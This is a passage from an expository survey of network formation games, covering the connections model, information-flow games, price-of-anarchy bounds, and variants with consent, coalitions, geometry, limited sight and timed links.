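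Distant players also matter less when benefits fade. Moving a player from ten steps away to nine saves 1 in the local connection model, but at δ = 0.5 it adds only about 0.001 to your benefit. Bringing one distant player next to you adds at most δ, however far away they were. The earlier proof that distances cannot exceed about 2√α relied on savings that grow with distance, so it does not apply here.

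### Hubs that may fail

A star also depends on its hub staying in the network. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu, 2026) extends the connections model to players who each survive with probability p. All players pay for their links before any failures occur, and only the survivors collect benefits, through the paths that remain. With p = 1, this is the original model.

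When p is below 1 and there are at least four players, there is also a range of link costs for which the best network has more links than the star and fewer than the complete network. With four players, δ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the cycle is the only optimum for c between about 0.205 and 0.259. Opposite players in the cycle have two routes to each other, so they stay connected if one intermediary fails.

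When failure is possible, overestimating reliability can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a planner with 30 players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.08 believes that p is 0.9 and builds the complete network. If p is really 0.3, expected welfare is about −30, whereas a network with 81 links would have given about 4.8. Lombardi and colleagues proved that a planner who chooses the best network for too low a p never does worse than by building nothing. When players form their own links, stability and welfare can still conflict.

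### Only friends and their friends

Jackson and Wolinsky also considered benefits that stop beyond some distance D. With D = 2, a player benefits only from friends and friends of friends. They proved that any two connected players in a stable network are at most 2D − 1 steps apart, which is 3 steps when D = 2.

de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues (2025), in *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization*, study a version with one-sided purchase in which friends and friends of friends count equally:

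cost(u) = α × (number of links u buys) + (number of players more than two steps from u).

This model is geodesic utility with b(1) = b(2) = 1 and b(d) = 0 beyond, written as a cost. The star is optimal for α up to n, and the empty network is optimal above that. If the outer players buy the links, the star is an equilibrium for α up to n − 1, since each link gives its buyer access to everybody. The empty network is an equilibrium whenever α is at least 1, because a first link reaches only one player, so an equilibrium exists at every price. For α between 1 and n − 1, both networks are equilibria, and the empty network costs n/α times as much as the star, which is 10 times as much for 100 players and α = 10.

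All other equilibria are connected, and for α ≥ 1 their diameter is at most 3, regardless of the number of players or the link cost. To see why, suppose u and v are four steps apart.

1. If somebody had bought a link to u, it would be worth at least α to them. The same link would be worth more to v, who would gain u and all of u's neighbours, including that buyer. So v would buy it. Hence nobody has bought a link to u, and by the same argument nobody has bought one to v.
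2. Both players therefore rely entirely on their own purchases. Suppose u's cost is at least as high as v's. Then u could drop all its links and buy exactly the ones that v bought. It would pay as much as v for links and have everybody within two steps whom v has, plus v's old blind spot, u itself. Its cost would be 1 lower than v's, so u would switch.

de la Haye and colleagues found an equilibrium that reaches the limit of 3. For benefits that stop at a general distance D, they obtained a limit of 2D − 1 when α exceeds 1, the same as Jackson and Wolinsky's limit for links with two-sided consent.

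A small diameter guarantees a low price of anarchy in the local connection model, but not here, because players may collectively buy far more links than they need. One family of equilibria starts with 2k + 1 base players, each linked to k of the others, where k is even. Every possible set of k + 1 base players has ⌈α⌉ satellites (α rounded up), each of whom buys links to everyone in that set. Any two such sets overlap, so all satellites are within two steps of one another. If a satellite dropped one of its links, it would have only k left, and the other k + 1 base players would form a set to which it had no links. It would lose the ⌈α⌉ satellites attached to that set and save only α.

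At α = 1.5 and k = 2, this gives five base players in a cycle and 20 satellites. The 25 players buy 65 links, while a star would need 24. Everybody is within two steps of everybody else in both networks, so the equilibrium costs 2.7 times the optimum. The ratio rises to 4.9 at k = 4, with 261 players, and to 7.0 at k = 6, with 3,445 players. It grows in proportion to log(n/α). Nobody knows whether connected equilibria can be much worse, since the best known upper bound is n/α.

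Much worse networks are stable if players consider only one link at a time. In a greedy equilibrium, no player gains by adding, dropping or replacing a single link. de la Haye and colleagues construct one for α between 1 and 2 from equal left, middle and right groups. Each middle player buys links to one left and one right partner, and each left player buys links to all right players except the one who shares their middle partner. With 100 players in each group, the network has 10,100 links, while a star would have 299. A left player who drops one link loses contact with both the right player and that player's middle partner, so dropping a single link isn't worthwhile.

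At α = 1.5, however, a left player could replace all 99 purchases with two links, one to another left player and one to that player's missing right partner. This would save 97 × 1.5 = 145.5 and put only 98 middle players out of range, so the network is not a Nash equilibrium. In Corbo and Parkes's game with linear distances and consent, checking one cut at a time was enough to rule out larger cuts, but here a player has to consider cuts and purchases together. Finding the best combination is NP-complete, so players in a large network may well settle for changing one link at a time.

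## Payoffs from information passed along links

In the games so far, players lost something with every extra step between them and others. Some news loses nothing when people repeat it, and then it matters only who can reach whom. In a game with information-passing utility, every player starts with one piece of information worth 1. A link brings in everything that the player at the other end knows, including what that player has learned through other links. If each link costs its buyer c, then

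payoff of i = (number of players whose information reaches i, counting i) − c × (number of links i buys).

Bala and Goyal distinguish two versions of this game. With one-way flow, only the player who buys a link receives information through it, as when a scientist reads a colleague's working paper. With two-way flow, both players receive information but only the buyer pays, as in a phone call paid for by the caller.

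### One-way flow and the wheel

With one-way flow, a player who buys no links receives no information from others, so each of the n players must buy at least one link for everyone to receive all the information. In the wheel, each player buys just one link, to the next player around the circle, receives all n pieces of information and has a payoff of n − c. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks*, an early version of their work, showed that the wheel is the only optimal network when c is below n − 1, and that the empty network is optimal when c is above n − 1.

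Many other networks can be equilibria. When c is below 1, a network is an equilibrium exactly when everyone receives all the information and removing any one link would leave someone without some of it. There are five such networks for three players, 58 for four, 1,069 for five and more than 20,000 for six.

In most of these networks, some player could switch to a different link without losing anything. Only the wheel is a strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed their links would be worse off. Suppose A and B both buy links to C. A could replace the link to C with one to B, who passes on C's information and everything that reaches C. A would learn at least as much for the same price. (If A already has a link to B, A can drop the one to C.) So in a strict equilibrium, no player has more than one buyer. If the network is connected, every player also has at least one buyer and buys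 at least one link. Every player therefore buys exactly one link and has exactly one buyer, and the wheel is the only connected network like that.

The empty network is also a strict equilibrium when c is above 1, because a first link costs more than the one piece of information it brings. No other strict equilibrium exists. A network that connects only some of the players can't be one, because an outsider would gain by linking to a connected player.

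With ten players and c = 2, each player in the wheel has a payoff of 10 − 2 = 8, for a total of 80. A player who dropped their link would be left with 1, and one who linked to someone farther along the wheel would miss the players in between. In the empty network each player has a payoff of 1 from their own information, for a total of 10 (or 0 if own information doesn't count). Adding one link would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0, and adding several at once would lower it further. Both networks are therefore equilibria, although the wheel has eight times the welfare of the empty network.

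A small group could do better than in the empty network, where each player gets 1, by forming links together. In a wheel of m players, each gets m − 2, so three players would only break even, but four or more would gain. An outsider who then linked to a wheel of four would get 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so the others would want to join too.

### Two-way flow and the star that its hub pays for

With two-way flow, every connected equilibrium is a tree. The buyer of any link on a cycle could stop paying for it and still receive everything through the rest of the cycle, because information loses no value over a longer path.

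In most trees, some player is again indifferent between two links. Suppose i buys a link to j, and j also has a link to k. Then i could link to k instead and still reach j through k, so the equilibrium isn't strict. In a strict equilibrium, a player who receives a link must have no other links. The only tree that satisfies this is a star whose hub buys all the links.

The hub gets only one piece of information from each link, so it pays for links only when c is below 1. With ten players and c = 0.5, the hub's payoff is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and each other player's is 10. The total of 95.5 is the highest possible, since every tree has nine links and gives everyone all the information.

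| Price c | Strict equilibria, one-way flow | Strict equilibria, two-way flow |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Wheel | Star paid for by its hub |
| From 1 to n − 1 | Wheel and empty network | Empty network |
| Above n − 1 | Empty network | Empty network |

In the middle row, two-way flow has better equilibria that are not strict. At c = 2, nine outer players could each buy a link to the hub, giving them a payoff of 8 each and the hub 10, for a total of 82. This equilibrium is not strict because an outer player would do equally well by linking to another outer player, who would pass on the same information. In the connections model, benefits fade with distance, so outer players prefer to link to the hub.

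### Whether players find these networks

An equilibrium is of limited interest if players never reach it, so Bala and Goyal studied a simple learning process for one-way flow. In each period, every player either keeps their links or, with some fixed probability, switches to the links that would have been best against everyone else's in the previous period. Players choose at random between equally good options.

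When c is below 1, this process reaches a wheel with certainty, whatever the first network. The proof describes a series of moves, made one at a time while everybody else stands still:

1. Some player P buys the fewest links that bring in everybody's information.
2. A player who has no links, except perhaps to P, now does best by linking only to P, who knows everything.
3. The next player links to the one who has just moved, who now knows everything too, and so on until all the players form a chain.
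4. P drops the old links and buys one to the end of the chain, which closes the wheel.

This series of moves has a positive probability from any starting network, so it eventually happens. Once the players form a wheel, none of them wants to change their links.

When c is between 1 and n − 1, the process ends in either a wheel or the empty network, and which one can depend on who moves first. Take three players and c = 1.5. A has links to B and C, and each of them has a link to A. If B moves first, B may switch its link to C, which is equally good. A can then drop its link to C, because B now passes on C's information, and the result is a wheel. If A moves first, A drops both links, since each costs 1.5 and brings in 1. C then switches its link to B to keep receiving two pieces of information. B's link to A brings in only A's information, which is worth less than the link costs, so B drops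 it. C then drops its link to B for the same reason, and the network is empty.

The bad outcome, an empty network, was rare in simulations. With c between 1 and 2, four players reached it only once or twice in 2,000 runs, and groups of five, six or seven never did. The process was also fast. Although seven players can form about four trillion different networks, they reached a wheel in fewer than 40 periods on average when c was below 1 and each player reconsidered with a probability of 0.4.

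These results depend on two details of the process. First, players choose randomly between equally good options, which moves them away from the thousands of equilibria that are not strict. Second, each player has some chance of keeping their current links, which prevents everybody from reacting at once. Without that chance, four players can alternate forever between two networks, each responding to links that the others are about to change.

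In a laboratory experiment, small groups formed much more efficient networks than large ones. Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, used the game with ten players and c = 2, with all amounts multiplied by ten. Participants could see the whole network and add or drop links at any moment for six minutes, but only the last five minutes counted for payment. Groups of ten built networks close to the wheel and achieved over 90% of its efficiency. Groups of 50, for whom a link cost ten times the value of one piece of information, achieved less than 50% because their networks split into pieces that did not exchange information.

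If just one of ten players in a wheel fails to buy a link, the wheel becomes a chain in which each player receives information only from those ahead of them, and the total payoff falls from 80 to 37. Participants in the large groups also tended to link to whoever had the most links. With one-way flow this is often a mistake, because a link's value depends on how much information reaches that person, including through others. In a separate experiment with two-way flow and benefits that fade with distance, groups of both sizes built networks with short paths and achieved over 80% efficiency.

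### News that travels only two links

In a wheel of 50 players, some information has to pass through 49 links, and some of it would very likely get lost. Bala and Goyal simulated a version of one-way flow in which information fades as it travels. In groups of moderate size, the players usually settled into small wheels with links between them.

Zeng (2024), in *Essays on Network Formation*, assumes that information travels at most two links. De la Haye and colleagues applied the same limit to two-way flow, but in Zeng's model only the player who buys a link receives information through it. Each player in a wheel therefore receives three pieces of information, counting their own. With ten players and a link cost of c = 0.5, the wheel's total payoff is only 25, and every player wants to buy more links.

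When c is below 1, the strict equilibria include a family of core-periphery networks. A few core players have links to one another in both directions. Each outer player buys links to all the core players, and exactly one core player buys a link back to each outer player, so every player is within two links of every other. With a single core player, the network is a star in which the hub and the outer players buy links to each other.

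These networks are strict equilibria if every core player has bought links to at least three outer players. To see why two aren't enough, suppose a core player A has bought links only to X and Y, and B is another core player. X could replace the link to A with one to Y. X would then receive Y's information directly and A's through B, and would lose nothing. If A also had a link to a third outer player Z, X would lose Z's information by switching.

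A network with ℓ core players has (ℓ + 1)n − 2ℓ links, so a larger core wastes more links. With 100 players, the star has 198 links and a network with 25 core players has 2,550. At c = 0.5, welfare is 9,901 in the star and 8,725 in the other network. In the original game with one-way flow, the strict equilibrium at this value of c was always optimal.

Zeng also examined whether occasional mistakes would lead players away from the worse equilibria. Suppose a network has two core players, and one mistakenly buys links to all of the other's outer players. The second core player can now drop its links to them and still receive everything through the first. The outer players no longer need the second core player, so they drop their links to it as well, leaving a star. But a single mistake can also turn a star into a network with two core players. If an outer player buys links to several others,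 the hub can drop its own links to them, and those players then link to the new core player. Because one mistake is enough in either direction, every core-periphery network that is a strict equilibrium can persist in the long run, including the inefficient ones.

### Paying for every link on the way

Zeng keeps the rule that a player pays only for links they buy, but Larrosa and Tohmé (2026) change it in *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs*. In their game, information flows one way and travels any distance, but a player pays 1 for every link on the paths that bring it to them. Larrosa and Tohmé compare this to internet users paying a small charge for each link they follow to reach a website. The pieces of information may differ in value, but each is worth more than 1.

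Suppose five players have information worth 2, 2, 4, 3 and 3. In a wheel, each player receives all 14 units and pays for four links at a cost of 1 each, despite having bought only one, for a payoff of 10. No network can give anyone more, since information from four other players must pass through at least four links. The wheel is therefore optimal, and Larrosa and Tohmé proved that every strict equilibrium is a wheel.

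A star with links in both directions also gives everybody a payoff of 10 in this example. But it isn't a strict equilibrium, because an outer player could link to another outer player instead of the center and get the same payoff. The empty network is not an equilibrium, because one piece of information is assumed to be worth more than a link costs, so a player gains from even a first link. In the example with c = 2, one piece of information was worth less than that cost, so no player in the empty network gained by adding a link.

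### Information that overlaps

Players' information usually overlaps. If two sensors in the same street record the same traffic jam, a driver who hears from one learns nothing new from the other. Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar (2015), in *Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents*, therefore measure a player's information by the entropy, in bits, of everything that reaches the player, which counts repeated information only once. The player's benefit rises with entropy, possibly at a decreasing rate. The buyer of a link pays for it, but information flows both ways.

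For example, suppose A, B and C have each seen the result of one coin toss, which gives each of them one bit of information. Each bit is worth 1 to anyone who has it, and a link costs c = 1.2. If they saw three different tosses, A and C could each buy a link to B and receive two new bits for 1.2. This is an equilibrium with a welfare of 9 − 2.4 = 6.6. But if A and B saw the same toss, nobody can learn more than one new bit, so nobody pays 1.2 for a link. The only equilibrium is then the empty network, with a welfare of 3. A planner would still build one link between A and C, because it would give both a new bit and raise welfare to 3.8. The price of anarchy, here the best possible welfare divided by that of the worst equilibrium, is 3.8/3, or about 1.27.

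Overlap also affects who is willing to buy links. At c = 0.4, the hub of a three-player star would normally buy both links. But if C is the hub and A and B saw the same toss, C buys a link to only one of them, because a link to the other would bring no new information. The player left out still wants to hear from C, so that player must buy the second link.

In the general model, Alaa and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists and that equilibrium networks again contain no cycles. If all links cost the same, the connected parts are stars, and at low link costs every equilibrium is efficient. If the cost depends on whom a player links to, overlap can make equilibria considerably worse than the optimum. The price of anarchy adds up gains and losses over all players, so it can fail to reflect that one player learns very little. They therefore introduce a second measure, the maximum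 information loss, to capture what individual players miss. In the coin example with an empty network, everybody knows one of the two available bits.

Players can also choose how much information to produce. If they would all find much the same information, only a small share of a large group produces any, and the rest get it through links. Galeotti and Goyal called this pattern the "law of the few". It fails when each player would find something different, because the number of producers can then grow in proportion to the group.

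### Competition for job news

Overlapping information is worth less to a player who already has it but does no harm, whereas only one person can take a job that several hear about. Calvó-Armengol's *Job contact networks* (2004) models workers who each lose their job with probability b and then hear of an opening with probability a. Unemployed workers who hear of an opening take the job, while those still employed pass the news to a randomly chosen unemployed contact. A link requires both workers to agree, and each pays c.

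Direct contacts help an unemployed worker find a job, but a contact is less useful the more other contacts they have, because those people compete for the same news. At a = b = 1/2, the worker has a 25% chance of getting a job through a given contact who knows nobody else. The chance falls to 18.75% if the contact knows one other person, and to 14.6% if they know two.

If everyone has the same number of contacts, an unemployed worker's chance of finding a job through them rises from 25% with one contact to a peak of 40.2% with seven, then slowly falls. Each new link helps the two workers who form it but exposes their existing contacts to more competition. When links take little effort, workers therefore form more of them than would be best for employment.

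The competition also rules out large stars. In a star with three outer workers, each has a 14.6% chance of getting a job through the hub. A link between two of them would raise each one's chance by another 16 percentage points, because an outer worker has few other contacts. If the link to the hub is worthwhile, this one is too, and the two workers form it. Larger stars are unstable for the same reason, although small ones can be stable if news can travel one link further.

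The arrangement of links affects unemployment even when their number is fixed. Four workers in a cycle have four links, and so do three workers in a triangle with a fourth attached to one of them. At a = b = 1/2, unemployment is 16.5% in the cycle and 17.1% in the other network. Workers can also form too few links, because a link forms only if both sides gain. For some prices and an odd number of workers, the only stable networks consist of separate pairs with one worker left over, although adding at least one more link would increase welfare.

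### Strangers who cannot choose their contacts

All of these games assume that players know the network well enough to choose exactly whom to link to. But at a conference where nobody knows anyone else, people can choose only how many others to talk to. Arieli, Baumann and Hann-Caruthers (2026) study this situation in *Anonymous Network Formation*, with two-way flow and benefits b(d) that decrease with distance. Each player chooses, possibly at random, how many links to form, and chance determines the partners. The paper looks for equilibria in which every player follows the same rule.

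The resulting network is random, even though every player is optimizing. Unlike in the standard random network of Erdős and Rényi, links do not appear independently of one another, because a player who links to one stranger has one fewer link for the rest. Only equilibria in which players choose between two consecutive numbers of links, such as six and seven, can survive small mistakes.

The number of links players buy depends on the price per link. Consider an example with many players in which b(1) = 0.5 and b(2) = 0.25, as in the connections model at δ = 0.5.

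| Price c | Links per player in equilibria that can survive small mistakes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | A fixed share of all players |
| From 0.25 to 0.5 | Roughly √n |
| Above 0.5 | Roughly √n, or a small number that does not grow with n |

When a link costs c = 0.1, every player is within two steps of every other. A direct link to another player raises the benefit from 0.25 to 0.5, but buying it adds nothing if that player has also bought it. If the others each link to a share x of all players, a link is worth 0.25 × (1 − x) on average, which equals its price when x is 60%. In that equilibrium, both players pay for the same link in 36% of pairs, and 16% of pairs have no link. Welfare would be highest at x = 80%, but players buy fewer links because they ignore what the other player gains.

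When a link's price is between 0.25 and 0.5, players buy links mainly to stay within two steps of everybody, and about √n links each are enough. If 10,000 players each buy 100 links, each has about 200 contacts, counting the links they receive, and two players have about four contacts in common on average. Above 0.5, a stranger's own information is worth less than the link, so players buy links only for the information they can reach through the stranger. In the equilibrium with few links, the network is still connected, but it looks like a tree for many steps around each player. The empty network is also an equilibrium at these prices.

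Arieli and colleagues found that strangers could do much better at any link price c above 0.25 if each player, with a very small probability, linked to everybody and otherwise bought no links. A few players would then become hubs by chance, and in a large group welfare would be about as high as if a planner had chosen the network. But this isn't an equilibrium, because a player who expects somebody else to become a hub can buy no links and get 0.25 from nearly everybody, whereas linking to everybody would bring only 0.5 − c per player.

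## Comparing efficiency bounds across models

In the sum game, an equilibrium tree costs less than five times the optimum. In the ten-player game with one-way information, the wheel has eight times the welfare of the empty network. The first figure is a bound on a ratio of costs and the second is a ratio of welfare, so comparing them doesn't show that selfish players lose more when they exchange information than when they want short paths.

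### What a ratio depends on

The eightfold ratio comes from total payoffs of 80 and 10, at a link price of 2. If players' own information doesn't count, each player's payoff falls by 1, the totals become 70 and 0, and the ratio is infinite. If each player received an extra 10 regardless of the network, the totals would be 180 and 110, and the ratio would be about 1.6.

One can also state the game in costs, so that a player pays for links and loses 1 for each player whose information doesn't arrive. The wheel then costs 20 and the empty network 90, a ratio of 4.5. Players make the same choices in all these versions, because adding a constant to a payoff doesn't change which option is best.

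The difference between the two networks is 70 every time, but it depends on the unit. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 100 without changing the ratio. The difference is therefore informative only if the unit is meaningful, while the ratio requires a meaningful zero point.

Cost ratios in distance games are fairly robust in this respect. Every distance is at least 1, so one could argue that a fair measure would count only the steps beyond the first. For the line of five players at α = 4, this raises the ratio from 56/48 to 36/28, or from about 1.17 to 1.29. For α ≥ 2, the unavoidable first steps make up at most half of the star's cost, so leaving them out can at most double any ratio, and a bound such as O(√α) still holds.

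Efficiency bounds also depend on which changes players may make. If a stability test checks fewer changes, more networks pass it, and some of them may be worse. An upper bound on inefficiency under the more lenient test therefore also holds under the stricter one. This follows only if the stricter test checks every change that the lenient one does, which is easy to get wrong.

Some papers also exclude certain equilibria as trivial, usually the empty network. When the empty network has zero welfare, excluding it can turn an infinite ratio into a small one.

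### When both ends must agree

Corbo and Parkes changed one rule of the sum game so that a link needs the consent of both players, and each pays α. Equilibrium networks are then those that are pairwise stable. Demaine and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy for this version is Θ(√α) for α up to n and Θ(n/√α) for larger α. With a million players and α = n, it is on the order of 1,000.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 1,000 lines of ten players each lead away from a hub, and α = 100. Cutting any link would disconnect somebody. A link between the hub and the player at the end of a line would bring that player nine steps closer to almost 10,000 others. But the hub would save only 25 steps, all within that line, at a cost of 100, so it refuses. Two players at the ends of different lines would each save 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100 steps by linking, which equals the cost, so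 neither would gain. In every other pair, the player nearer the hub would save less than 100.

The network is therefore pairwise stable, and it costs about 5.5 times as much as the star. With enough lines of √α players each, the ratio is close to √α/2. This network is not an equilibrium in the sum game, because every end player would buy a link to the hub without needing the hub's consent.

The oldest distance argument still shows that the ratio grows no faster than √α. If two players are 2k steps apart, a link between them would shorten each one's total distance to the others by at least k², so both would agree to it once k² exceeds α. The sharper arguments for the sum game fail here because they have a distant player buy a link to a central one, who can now refuse. Once α exceeds n, links account for most of the star's cost, so long distances matter less and the ratio falls.

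Requiring consent increases inefficiency more in the max game, where Schlegel found a ratio of 2^Θ(√log n) at α = 1 without consent. For example, a network of three lines of 100 players each, all leading away from a hub, is pairwise stable at any link price α. If two unlinked players added a link, the one nearer the hub would still be just as far from the end of another line, so that player would pay for the link and gain nothing. At α = 1 this network costs about 38 times as much as the star. Demaine and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy with consent is Θ(n/(α+1)) for α up to n, and at most 2 for larger α.

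### One swap at a time

Alon and colleagues study a swap game in which links have no cost and a player can replace any of their links, regardless of who created it. They measure efficiency by the network's diameter.

When players care about the sum of distances, the only stable trees are stars. Suppose a tree contains a path v–a–b–w. Removing the path's three links splits the tree into four parts, which contain V, A, B and W players respectively.

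- If v replaces the link to a with one to b, v gets one step closer to B + W players and one step farther from A players. Stability requires B + W ≤ A.
- If w replaces the link to b with one to a, the same reasoning requires A + V ≤ B.

Adding the two conditions gives V + W ≤ 0, which is impossible because the counts include v and w themselves. So no stable tree has two players three steps apart.

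Alon and colleagues proved that every stable network of n players has a diameter of at most 2^O(√log n). The largest diameter they found was 3, in a network of 13 players. They conjectured that the true limit is a power of log n. Part of their argument relied on another of their conjectures, about distance-uniform networks, that Lavrov and colleagues later disproved.

They also argued that these upper bounds apply to the local connection model at every price, because a Nash equilibrium must withstand swaps as well as other deviations. But in the local connection model, only the buyer of a link can replace it. The line A–B–C–D–E, which is a tree but not a star, is a Nash equilibrium at α = 4 in which B bought the link to A. If A could swap that link for one to C, its distances would sum to 8 instead of 10, so the line fails the swap test. Demaine and colleagues had separately proved the similar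 bound for the sum game, so that bound doesn't depend on this argument.

### Larger groups

The game that requires cooperation has worse outcomes than the one that doesn't, which seems odd. Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues attribute the worse outcomes to how little cooperation pairwise stability allows (*The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation*, 2022).

If two players can swap links as well as add them, the 1,000 lines break up. The hub can replace its link to the nearest player in a line with a link to the fifth player. The hub then pays for as many links as before, and its distances within that line sum to 35 instead of 55. The fifth player pays 100 for the additional link and gets four steps closer to almost everybody. The player who used to be next to the hub is now five steps away but cannot block the swap, because either end can cut a link.

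Friedrich and colleagues proved that, for equilibrium trees, such swaps reduce the price of anarchy from Θ(√α) to Θ(log α) for α up to n. The price of anarchy is constant if any three players can change their links together. A coalition may cut any of its members' links and add links between members, provided that every member gains. For networks that aren't trees, they allowed coalitions of any size and proved a constant bound for α up to n^(1−ε) and for α above n log n. Between those ranges, their bound grows slightly more slowly than log n.

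Coalitions also help in the sum game, where links need no consent. Janus and de Keijzer proved that for α ≥ 2, a network that no coalition can improve costs at most 3/2 times the optimum.

But cooperation has a limit, because players can't pay each other. Gawendowicz and colleagues gave links different lengths. The distance along a link is its length, and each end pays α times that length. Take three players and α = 4, with the following possible links:

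- A–B has length 0.
- B–C has length 1.
- A–C has length 5.

Suppose A is linked to B and C. Replacing the long link with B–C would reduce the social cost from 60 to 12, but B would have to pay 4 for the new link and would save exactly 4 in distance. B therefore has no reason to agree, and no coalition can offer B anything. The ratio of the two social costs is 5, which is α + 1 for α = 4. The same example works for every α, so even a coalition of all players can't guarantee a ratio below α + 1. The upper bound on the ratio is 2(α + 1).

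This example can't occur with real cables, since A can't be 5 away from C if B is right beside A and only 1 away from C. When lengths are metric (no direct link is longer than a detour), cooperation again lowers the price of anarchy. For α up to n, it is Θ(α) under pairwise stability and Θ(√α) if coalitions of any size can form. The improvement comes from letting several players propose links jointly. If only one player can propose and the others can only accept or refuse, the price of anarchy is at least of order √α, and the best known upper bound is α + 1. Once α exceeds n², the price of anarchy is of order n whatever coalitions form.

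### Prices set by geometry

In *Geometric Network Creation Games*, Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020) proved that the price of anarchy with metric link lengths is exactly (α + 2)/2. Lengths alone therefore make the price of anarchy grow with α, even if a player can buy a link without the other player's consent.

In a hypothetical village, player C lives at the centre and many others live half a kilometre from C, each on a separate road. Player X lives on another road, one kilometre from C. The price of a link is α = 4 per kilometre. The best network follows the roads, so any two of the villagers who live half a kilometre from C are 1 km apart. If X instead buys a direct link to everybody, and every route goes through X, those two villagers are 3 km apart.

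No player gains by changing this network. A villager could buy the link to C for 2, but C's only other link leads back to X, so the purchase would shorten just one distance, from 2.5 to 0.5 km, and the saving of 2 would only equal the price. A link to another villager costs 4 and also saves 2. X can't drop a link without being cut off from someone. With many villagers, the network's total cost is close to (4 + 2)/2 = 3 times the optimum.

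In the sum game, every link costs the same, even one that leads to only one useful player. Here the useful links are short and cheap, but each is worth buying only if enough others exist. This equilibrium doesn't depend on an exact tie, unlike the expensive equilibria of the max game. If the villagers lived 0.51 km from C, they would strictly prefer not to buy, and the ratio would still be about 2.96.

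Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues gave an upper bound of ((α + 2)/2)² for the case without the metric condition. Later work lowered it to 2(α + 1), so the ratio grows in proportion to α in that case too.

### Players who see only part of the network

In the models so far, every player knows the whole network. *Locality-based Network Creation Games* (Bilò, Gualà and colleagues, 2016) lets players see only the part within k steps of them. They don't know what lies beyond it, or even how many other players there are, and they change their links only if they would gain in every network consistent with what they see. They therefore reject some changes that would help them, so more networks are stable and the price of anarchy can only rise.

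In the max game with k = 20 and α = 20, a cycle of 1,000 players is stable if each player bought the link to the next. Each player sees a line of 20 players on either side and doesn't know that the ends meet. An additional link costs 20 and can reduce the farthest visible distance by at most 19. Replacing the link a player bought leaves the end of the other side 20 steps away, and dropping it seems to cut off half of the visible players. But each player is actually 500 steps from the farthest player, and the cycle costs about 24 times as much as the star. With full knowledge, no equilibrium at this α costs more than three times the optimum.

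In the sum game with α up to n, the price of anarchy is at least of order n/k when k is below a certain multiple of the cube root of α. Once k is above some multiple of √α, limited sight makes no difference, because no distance in a stable network exceeds k and every player sees the whole network.

Much of the efficiency loss comes from the players' pessimism. *Network Creation Games: Think Global – Act Local* (Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner, 2015) lets players try out any change within k steps and observe its actual cost. The upper bounds for the sum game then come close to those with full knowledge. But the price of anarchy still isn't constant, because a player may need a link to somebody out of reach. In some trees, no single change within k steps would help anyone, but one link to a distant player would reduce somebody's cost by a factor of order (log n)/k.

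### Links available only at certain times

A satellite link or a leased line may operate only during a fixed time slot. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player pays α to keep a link open for one time step and chooses the step. A message can take several links only if each opens later than the one before. Distance is the number of links on the shortest such route, and each player's cost includes the sum of its distances to the other players, as in the sum game.

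A star no longer connects everybody. If A's link to the hub opens before B's, A can send to B but B can't send to A. For α ≥ 2 and at least four players, the best network has two hubs and 2n − 4 links. The outer players' links to one hub open in a certain order, and their links to the other hub open in the reverse order, so every message can go through one of the two hubs.

The complete network with all links open at time 1 is an equilibrium at every link price α. Because the links are all open at the same time, no message can travel over two of them, so a player who dropped a link would lose all contact with the player at the other end. With 100 players and α = 10, this network costs 59,400 and the best network costs 21,368. The ratio of the two costs approaches α/4 + 1/2 as the number of players grows.

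In the ordinary sum game, players at this price would drop nearly all of these links, because they could take a detour through others' links. Here the players have given every link the same time, which rules out every detour, and no player can restore one alone. Bui-Xuan and colleagues conjecture that the price of anarchy is unbounded as n grows. The complete network already proves this if α grows too, since the ratio is about n/8 at α = n. For α below 2, they found a price of anarchy of at most 4/3, as in the ordinary game.

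In other versions, players care only whether a message can arrive, not about distance. In *Temporal Network Creation Games* (2023), the times when links open are given, and players choose only which links to buy. The ratio can be of order log n, because a hypercube in which each player has log₂ n links can be an equilibrium. *Temporal Network Creation Games: The Impact of Flexible Labels* (2026) lets players choose the times, and some times may cost more than others.

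### Routes that always get closer

Small devices often can't store a map of the network, but they can use greedy routing, where each device passes a message to a neighbour that is closer to the destination than itself. In *Greedy Routing Reachability Games*, Lenzner and Machaira (2026) place players at fixed points in space. Each player wants to reach everybody by greedy routing with as few links as possible, and path length doesn't matter.

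If only the buyer can send through a link, every equilibrium is optimal. For each destination, a player u needs a neighbour closer to that destination than u is. Let φ(u) be the smallest number of neighbours that achieves this. It depends only on the players' positions, so other players' purchases cannot reduce it. Each player u therefore buys φ(u) links both in equilibrium and in the best network.

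If both ends can use a link, each link gives two players a neighbour. In an equilibrium, no player u buys more than φ(u) links. In any working network, each player needs at least φ(u) neighbours, so even the best network has at least half as many links as the sum of all φ(u). An equilibrium therefore has at most twice as many links as the best network. For players in a plane, Lenzner and Machaira showed that the worst-case ratio is between 1.75 and 1.8. These bounds compare only numbers of links, so they don't rule out long detours.

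### A wish for tightly knit neighbours

A person's friends are often friends with each other. *A Clustering Coefficient Network Formation Game*, by Brautbar and Kearns, studies a game in which each player's payoff is their clustering coefficient minus α for each link they buy. This coefficient is the share of pairs of the player's neighbours who are linked, or 0 if the player has fewer than two neighbours. If the number of players is a multiple of three, separate triangles in which everybody buys one link are optimal, and each player's payoff is 1 − α.

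Suppose instead that one triangle forms and everybody else is alone. An outsider can form a triangle with two of its members by buying a link to each, for a payoff of 1 − 2α. This isn't worthwhile when α ≥ 1/2, so the network is an equilibrium, with 3/n of the optimal welfare. With 300 players, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 100. When α < 1/2, the outsiders join, and Brautbar and Kearns proved that the ratio has an upper bound that depends on α but not on n. The bound is loose. At α = 1/3 it is 1,944, although all the equilibria they constructed have small ratios.

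These are welfare ratios. They exclude the empty network, whose welfare is 0, and equilibria in which an agent buys links for a payoff of zero.

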